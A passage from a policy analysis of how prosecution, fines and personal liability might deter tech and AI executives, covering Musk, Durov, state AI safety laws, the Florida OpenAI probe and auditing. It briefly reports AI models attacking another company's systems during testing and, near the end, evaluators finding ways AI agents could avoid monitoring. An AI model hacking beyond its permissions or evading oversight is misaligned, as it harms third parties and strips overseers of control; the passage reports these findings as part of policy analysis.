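The Wisconsin matter could still lead to a criminal charge. Musk handed out $1 million checks to voters at a rally before a state Supreme Court election in 2025. Wisconsin law prohibits giving people something of value to get them to vote. His lawyers argued that the recipients were spokespeople for a campaign against "activist judges" and that the payments were political speech, not payments for votes. *Elon Musk's legal problems have gone international, so naturally he's doing politics* (Weisberger,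 2026) reports that the state elections commission, which has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, voted 5–1 to refer two complaints to a local district attorney. Weisberger calls the complaints "charges", but a referral only asks a prosecutor to consider bringing charges.

These cases are weak evidence about whether Musk fears prosecution, because a person who runs several large companies will have more contact with regulators than most people, even if he tries to obey every rule.

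### Prosecution across borders

The French investigation of X poses a different threat because Musk cannot settle it with a US agency. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) describes a February 2026 search of X's Paris office by French police and Europol, the European police agency. Investigators were examining whether X had manipulated its algorithms. They were also examining Holocaust denial and sexualised images of women and children produced by Grok, the chatbot available on X. Prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning on April 20, but he did not appear.

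In May, the Paris prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), the prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, X's former chief executive and three companies under formal investigation. French judges can take this step when they see serious or consistent evidence that a person was involved in an offence. Being under formal investigation is closer to being charged than to being a suspect, but it does not mean that the case will go to trial. Musk denied the initial accusations and called the investigation politically motivated.

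Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk* that the request had not been granted by late August, when Johanna Brousse, who leads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was still pressing for it in a forthcoming book. In October, the French foreign minister accused Musk of organising online harassment of European leaders, according to AFP's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026). This was a political accusation, not a legal finding, and it may even help Musk argue that the case is political, although a minister's opinion is little guide to the evidence the judges have.

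Missing a summons protects Musk only partly. Reuters reports that the judges could issue a warrant that would have the same effect as placing him under formal investigation. It could also make travel to France, and perhaps to other European countries, risky for him. But as long as he stays in the United States, France would need American help to arrest him. Extradition treaties normally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, which could be difficult to show for decisions about an algorithm.

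French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, when his private jet landed near Paris in August 2024. Four days later, judges placed him under formal investigation on suspicion of complicity in crimes that people committed through Telegram, including drug dealing and the distribution of child sexual abuse images, and of refusing to give information to the authorities. He had to post bail of €5 million, report to the police twice a week and stay in France. The judges later relaxed and then lifted the travel restrictions.

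Durov, a French citizen, denies wrongdoing and has argued that it is misguided to charge a chief executive with crimes that other people commit on a platform. In July 2026, investigating judges questioned him for a fourth time, in a session that lasted more than six hours. His lawyers said that almost two years of investigation had produced no evidence to support the accusations, according to KP.UA's *Дурова допитали у Франції вчетверте*. The investigation was still open at the end of that month, when a lawyer for Durov told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he had nothing to say about its progress (*Адвокат Дурова ответил на вопрос о расследовании дела во Франции* (2026)).

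Bankman-Fried and Zhao both lived outside the United States. The Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried at the request of the United States and extradited him within ten days. Zhao travelled from the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, to plead guilty in Seattle. The plea agreement offered him a way to end the case and keep Binance in business. Living abroad can lower the chance of arrest, but it is less useful to an executive who wants to do business with American banks and travel freely.

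### Whether Telegram and X changed their conduct

Telegram began to cooperate more with the authorities within a month of Durov's arrest. In September 2024, Durov announced that Telegram would respond to valid legal requests by giving police the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules. Its published policy had previously provided for this only in terrorism cases. Telegram also removed some features that criminals had used, and in December it joined a programme that helps platforms detect known images of child sexual abuse.

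For the United States, Telegram reported answering 14 requests, affecting 108 users, in the first nine months of 2024. By the end of the year, the total had reached 900 requests and 2,253 users. About 98 percent of the year's answered requests therefore came in the last quarter.

Durov gave a different explanation. He said that Telegram had been able to disclose data since 2018 in most countries and had only made its rules more uniform. He attributed an increase in European requests to authorities finally using the contact point required by the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms that had applied to Telegram since February 2024. As evidence that little had changed, he pointed to steady figures elsewhere:

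| Requests Telegram said it had answered in 2024 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 75 | 63 | 65 |
| India | 2,461 | 2,151 | 2,380 |

These figures show that Telegram was already cooperating with some governments before the arrest. They do not rule out an effect from the arrest, because the new policy came only a week before the end of September. The American increase came afterwards, and the EU law does not explain it.

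Part of that increase may have come from police sending more requests. American detectives who thought that Telegram ignored all requests had no reason to send one, and news of the arrest and the new policy would have given them a reason. To separate this effect from a change in Telegram's willingness to comply, researchers would need to know how many valid requests it received in each period and what share it answered. Telegram also had business reasons to change. Durov had talked about a possible stock market listing, which would be harder for a service known as a refuge for criminals.

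The timing still makes the arrest the most likely cause of at least some of the change, but this is not quite the same as deterrence. Durov could not leave France, and judges suspected him of refusing to cooperate, so helping the police could also improve his own defence. A founder who is free and lives elsewhere does not have that incentive. General deterrence would require other platforms to change because of what happened to Durov, and nobody has measured whether they did.

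Durov's cooperation has limits. According to Petrov (2026), in *Павла Дурова вновь допросили во Франции*, he has said that Telegram would leave France rather than meet certain demands from French officials, and has warned of data leaks if the government gains access to encrypted chats. The threat of prosecution may have persuaded him to identify suspects without changing his position on encryption. He treats that position as a matter of principle, and Telegram's reputation with its users partly depends on it.

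The evidence that the prospect of prosecution changed X's behavior is even weaker. In January 2026, X restricted Grok's ability to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. French prosecutors were already investigating X, but the search of its office and the summons to Musk came later. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and British and Californian authorities had opened investigations. X may have been responding to any of these actions, or to the public anger that prompted them.

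Musk's posts have not become noticeably more restrained. AFP reported that in October 2026 he described immigration to France as a gradual invasion in a post to his 241.5 million followers. This does not show that the French investigation has failed to deter him, because such political opinions differ from the offences that prosecutors are investigating. A better test would be whether X changed its algorithm or its handling of illegal images more in France than in countries without a criminal case.

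### What case histories leave out

Famous prosecutions did not stop some other founders from committing fraud. When Javice sold Frank to JPMorgan in 2021, Holmes had been under indictment for three years and prosecutors had just charged Milton. In June 2022, five months after a jury convicted Holmes, Bankman-Fried's hedge fund was using FTX customers' money to repay its lenders. It is impossible to tell from these cases how many founders were deterred, because a founder who read about Holmes and decided to give investors the correct sales figures would not appear in a court record.

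A list of convictions makes prosecution look more successful than it is, because it leaves out acquittals. Mike Lynch, founder of the British software company Autonomy, sold it to Hewlett-Packard for about $11 billion in 2011. US prosecutors accused him of inflating Autonomy's revenue, and Britain extradited him in 2023 after a long legal fight. A jury acquitted him of every charge in 2024, though another jury had convicted Autonomy's finance chief in 2018. Investigations that end without a charge are even less visible than acquittals, and they are far more common than trials of famous founders.

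Famous cases are also unusual. An executive who mostly remembers Bankman-Fried may overestimate the likely sentence for fraud, which averages under three years, while one who mostly remembers a billionaire settling with the SEC may underestimate the chance of a serious penalty. Either impression could influence behaviour, even if it is wrong.

Researchers could test whether convictions make founders more honest by comparing the revenue and customer numbers that start-ups gave investors with later audited figures, before and after a conviction in the same industry. Private companies seldom publish either set of numbers, so researchers would probably need venture capital funds' files. Those funds may not want to reveal how often founders misled them.

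## What the law can threaten AI developers and their executives with

In the United States, an AI executive can go to prison for lying about a dangerous model, but usually not for building or releasing one. The state laws written specifically for advanced AI provide only for civil fines on the company. In 2026 members of Congress proposed harsher laws, and Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

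### Which misconduct is already a crime

General criminal law applies to AI companies as it does to any other business. Four federal offences seem most relevant to their executives, with these maximum prison terms:

- Wire fraud, such as deceiving investors about how safe or capable a model is: 20 years.
- Destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation: 20 years.
- Wilfully breaking export controls, for example by shipping restricted AI chips without a licence: 20 years.
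- Knowingly making an important false statement to a federal agency: usually five years.

All four offenses depend on what the defendant knew or intended, so an executive who releases a model after an honest but careless safety review commits none of them.

Carelessness that kills people can be a crime. In 2020 the utility Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after one of its old power lines started a wildfire in California. The criminal fine was about $3.5 million, and prosecutors charged no executives. A state prosecutor could bring a similar case against an AI developer, but proving that a chatbot's answers caused a user to kill someone would be much harder than proving that worn equipment started a fire.

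Autonomous AI systems can also make it harder to hold anyone criminally responsible. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during internal testing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Prosecutors could charge an employee who deliberately broke into the same systems. But federal hacking law generally requires intent, and a court cannot punish a model, so prosecutors may have nobody to charge unless someone at OpenAI meant the attack to happen.

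### The fines in AI safety laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws on catastrophic risk from AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

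Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although California exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. New York's penalties take effect on January 1, 2027, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026). Illinois chose the same maximum fines as New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

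The European Union's AI Act sets much larger fines. They apply to general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and to prohibited uses of AI, such as manipulating people in harmful ways.

| Law | Who pays | Maximum fine | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developer | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developer | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | None |
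| Illinois SB 315 | Large developer | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Company providing the model | €15 million or 3 percent of yearly worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | None |
| EU AI Act, prohibited uses | Company that breaks the ban | €35 million or 7 percent of yearly worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | None |

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the fine, and no provision makes a chief executive or director pay it. The definition of a developer could in theory cover an individual, but one person is unlikely to train such a model alone and earn half a billion dollars a year. The EU Act leaves some penalties to its member states, whose criminal laws can go further. Italy, for example, made it a crime in 2025 to spread harmful deepfakes, but that offence is aimed at the people who spread them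 rather than AI developers.

The state laws could still make criminal cases easier. Once a company has to publish its safety practices, prosecutors can compare them with its internal records. A chief executive who knowingly gave investors false safety results might face a federal fraud charge, and the company could face a $1 million civil fine in California for the same statement. SB 53 also lets developers report incidents under an equivalent federal standard, if the state has approved one. A developer who did so and lied to a federal agency could be committing a federal crime.

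Legislators sharply reduced the fines before the laws took their current form. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York had originally allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have capped fines at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximums would have been $50 million and $150 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

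The laws also cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, most of the duties won't apply to those models. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a covered model.

### How large the fines are for a company like Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute. A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of that revenue, and a $3 million fine about 23 minutes. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, but a company of that size can easily pay $1 million.

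A court might count several violations in one case, but even 50 violations at $1 million each would cost Anthropic only six and a half hours of revenue. An EU fine of 3 percent of yearly revenue would cost any company 11 days of revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require developers to be able to shut down their models immediately. It would allow fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare*. The maximum fine is about 11 percent of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter.

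The gain from breaking the rule matters more for deterrence than the size of the company. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model early without a safety test it had promised to run. If it had a 1/3 chance of being caught and fined $1 million, the expected fine would be about $333,000. Even if the fine were certain, it would take back only 1 percent of the gain.

A developer that violates the law risks more than a fine. If it hides a serious incident, it may lose government contracts, business customers, investors and researchers, and injured people may sue it under other laws. These losses could easily exceed $1 million, which gives a safety-conscious board good reason to comply.

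Such losses depend on outsiders finding out, however. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the state's yearly summaries will be anonymous. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report incidents, but it also lets them report without damage to their reputations. A lawsuit by the attorney general would be public, and the publicity might harm a large developer more than any other part of the suit.

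### Ways to make executives personally liable

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in American food and drug law, managers can be convicted if they had the authority to prevent an offence and failed to do so, even if they did not know about it. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, who had been fined a total of $250 over a rat-infested warehouse. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two executives of an egg producer whose contaminated eggs had made many people ill. They had pleaded guilty as responsible officers, without admitting that they knew about the contamination.

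Under the doctrine, prosecutors do not have to prove knowledge, which is the hardest part of most white-collar cases. A manager can still avoid conviction by showing that they were powerless to prevent the offence. But prosecutors could not use the doctrine to enforce the state AI laws as they stand, because breaking those laws is not a crime. Many people would also object to imprisoning someone for an offence they knew nothing about, which is one reason the maximum sentence for a first offence under the food and drug law is only a year.

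The narrower Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and finance chief of a public company to certify its financial reports. Either can receive up to ten years in prison for knowingly certifying a false report, or up to 20 years for doing so wilfully. Signing makes it harder for executives to claim they never looked at the accounts, but prosecutors still have to prove the executives knew the accounts were wrong. Richard Scrushy, head of the health care company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under this provision. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud, but a jury acquitted him of every charge in 2005.

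Early drafts of SB 1047 would have brought a similar rule to AI by making developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Some start-up investors warned that founders could go to prison for honest mistakes. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, answered that perjury requires a deliberate lie. He was right, although a founder might still fear an investigation into whether a false statement was deliberate. Legislators removed the perjury provision in August 2024, a month before the veto.

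In Britain, the Online Safety Act of 2023 mostly punishes managers for obstructing the regulator, Ofcom, rather than for harm caused by their company's service. Ofcom can demand information from a company and require it to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company then commits an offence, such as giving false information, and the named manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it, the manager is also guilty of an offence. Executives can also be guilty if their consent or neglect leads the company to disobey certain orders on protecting children. The maximum prison term is two years. This approach may be the most practical model for AI, because it is much easier to prove that someone defied a written order than that their design decision caused harm.

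There is little direct evidence on how well any of these rules deter executives. Some of the best evidence on personal liability comes from banking in nineteenth-century New England. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, 2021) studies laws that protected newly married women's property from their husbands' creditors. Bankers who married after these laws passed had less of their family's wealth at risk. Their banks borrowed more, were more likely to break lending rules and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. This suggests that managers take fewer risks when they could lose their own money, but it does not show how a modern executive would respond to a small chance of prison.

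### The Florida investigation of OpenAI

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A suspect is charged with killing two people and injuring six. Uthmeier alleged that ChatGPT advised the suspect on weapons, timing and location, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). An OpenAI spokeswoman quoted by Fortune (2026) called the shooting a tragedy but said the company was not responsible for it.

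Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". Under Florida law, a person who helps or advises someone to commit a crime can be as guilty as the one who commits it (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). But prosecutors normally have to prove that the helper intended the crime to happen. Since ChatGPT is not a person, they would have to prove that the company or its employees had that intent, or rely on a different offence. The French investigation of X and Grok raises a similar problem.

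The state demanded OpenAI's policies on threats by users and on reporting crimes to the police. It also asked for charts showing the company's executives and senior managers on three dates, including the day of the shooting. The charts could help prosecutors work out who was responsible for which decision, but Uthmeier spoke of possible charges against the corporation, not against any individual.

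Florida has so far gone further in civil court. It sued OpenAI on June 1, and on September 28 it asked for an order to stop the company from developing its models, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that the request is part of the June civil lawsuit. If a court granted the order, it would cost OpenAI far more than any fine in the state AI laws, so civil cases can threaten an AI company more than some criminal ones.

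### Bills that would create new crimes

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. How much such a law would frighten executives depends largely on what prosecutors would have to prove. If they had to prove that someone intended the attack, the bill would add little to existing law. If they only had to prove that the agent carried it out, companies might become much more careful, or might stop offering useful agents.

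Hawley and three other senators had already announced a bill on chatbots and children in October 2025. Roll Call (2025) reported that it would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots have sexually explicit conversations with children or encourage them to harm themselves or others. A criminal conviction would damage a company's reputation more than a civil fine would, but penalties on companies do little to change executives' own risk.

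The harshest proposal, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill unveiled on September 23, 2026, included a new cabinet-level department to police the industry. The government could dissolve a company that broke the ban, and the people in charge could face up to 20 years in prison. Gizmodo considers the bill a long shot under the current administration.

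A ban of this kind could be easier to enforce than the law against accounting fraud. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and they need enormous data centres, so inspectors would know where to look. The definition is a bigger problem. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say existing models already qualify, while a developer could argue for years that a much stronger one did not. Klepper and Nagin predicted that people fear prosecution less when the law is ambiguous. A court may also strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give fair warning.

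### How personal liability could affect safety work

The main argument for personal liability is that it reaches the people who make the decisions. A chief executive who must sign a safety statement will probably ask more questions before a release. Personal liability may also strengthen the company's safety staff, because a researcher who thinks a model needs another month of testing has more influence if the chief executive could be prosecuted for ignoring the warning.

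Personal liability may also discourage people from looking for problems. Suppose a safety researcher writes a memo estimating a 5 percent chance that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If prosecutors must prove that executives knew about the danger, the memo is evidence against any executive who read it. Lawyers might then advise the company to run fewer tests, write less down or send every finding through the legal department, which would protect executives from prosecution but put the public in more danger.

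This risk depends heavily on how legislators define the offence. If the offence is failing to take reasonable steps, as in part of the British law, the memo can help the defence, because it shows that the company looked for dangers. An executive who ordered no tests would then be in a worse position than one who ordered them and responded sensibly. But after a disaster, a jury would have to decide what had been reasonable in a field where experts disagree. Executives might also produce paperwork that protects them without making the model safer.

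American pilots who unintentionally break an aviation rule can usually avoid a penalty if they promptly report it to a confidential system run by NASA, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. AI laws could similarly protect people who quickly report their own mistakes and punish those who hide them.

Even company fines can discourage candour. Under the state laws, a developer can be fined for breaking its own safety framework, so each specific promise adds legal risk. A company that promises to stop training if a model passes a certain test takes on more risk than one that promises to "consider appropriate measures". The threat of punishment may therefore make companies more likely to keep their commitments, but also lead them to commit to less.

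It is unclear how large these effects would be for AI companies. Chilean purchasing officers changed their behaviour to avoid audits, which makes the worry plausible. But some executives would avoid writing down bad news even without criminal liability, because civil plaintiffs and journalists could use it too.

### Whistleblowers, auditors and resident evaluators

Legislators can also make misconduct easier to detect without threatening anyone with prison. Reviews of corporate deterrence found more support for regulatory measures such as inspections than for punishment alone. This approach also suits AI because outsiders know little about what developers do before they release a model.

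California's law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. The company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employees can sue over retaliation themselves and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

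Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must share the reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter, except with those who are accused. This could matter a great deal for prosecutions, because a director who received a warning cannot easily claim later to have known nothing about it.

The protection does not cover employees in other roles, who must rely on California's general whistleblower law. It also does not cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no section on whistleblowers, so employees there also depend on general labour law.

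None of the three state laws offers whistleblowers a reward, which may be a more serious weakness. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. In industries without such rewards, employees exposed only 14 percent. Health care also differs in other ways, but the gap is large. Even 30 percent of a $1 million fine would be poor compensation for a well-paid AI researcher who might never work in the industry again.

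Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from self-reported compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as it read before the governor signed it, gives auditors access to unredacted documents. The lead auditor must sign the results, and the company must publish a redacted report within 30 days. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the findings.

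The developer still chooses and pays its own auditor, who may want to be hired again next year. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For half the factories in their field experiment, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Illinois could copy this by assigning auditors itself, although few organisations have the expertise to audit an AI developer.

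Some developers have gone further voluntarily. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Such evaluators could act as sentinels in Nagin's sense, since they are present while the company is making its decisions.

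Outside testers have already changed one company's practice. After three weeks of tests at OpenAI, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research reported several ways the company's AI agents could avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring some of its training when the tests began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. Nobody had to prove intent or win a trial, but OpenAI had agreed to the tests and had its own reasons to fix the problem. Evaluators will probably have less influence when fixing a problem means delaying a profitable release. Without a legal right to stay, they also depend on the permission of the company they are evaluating.
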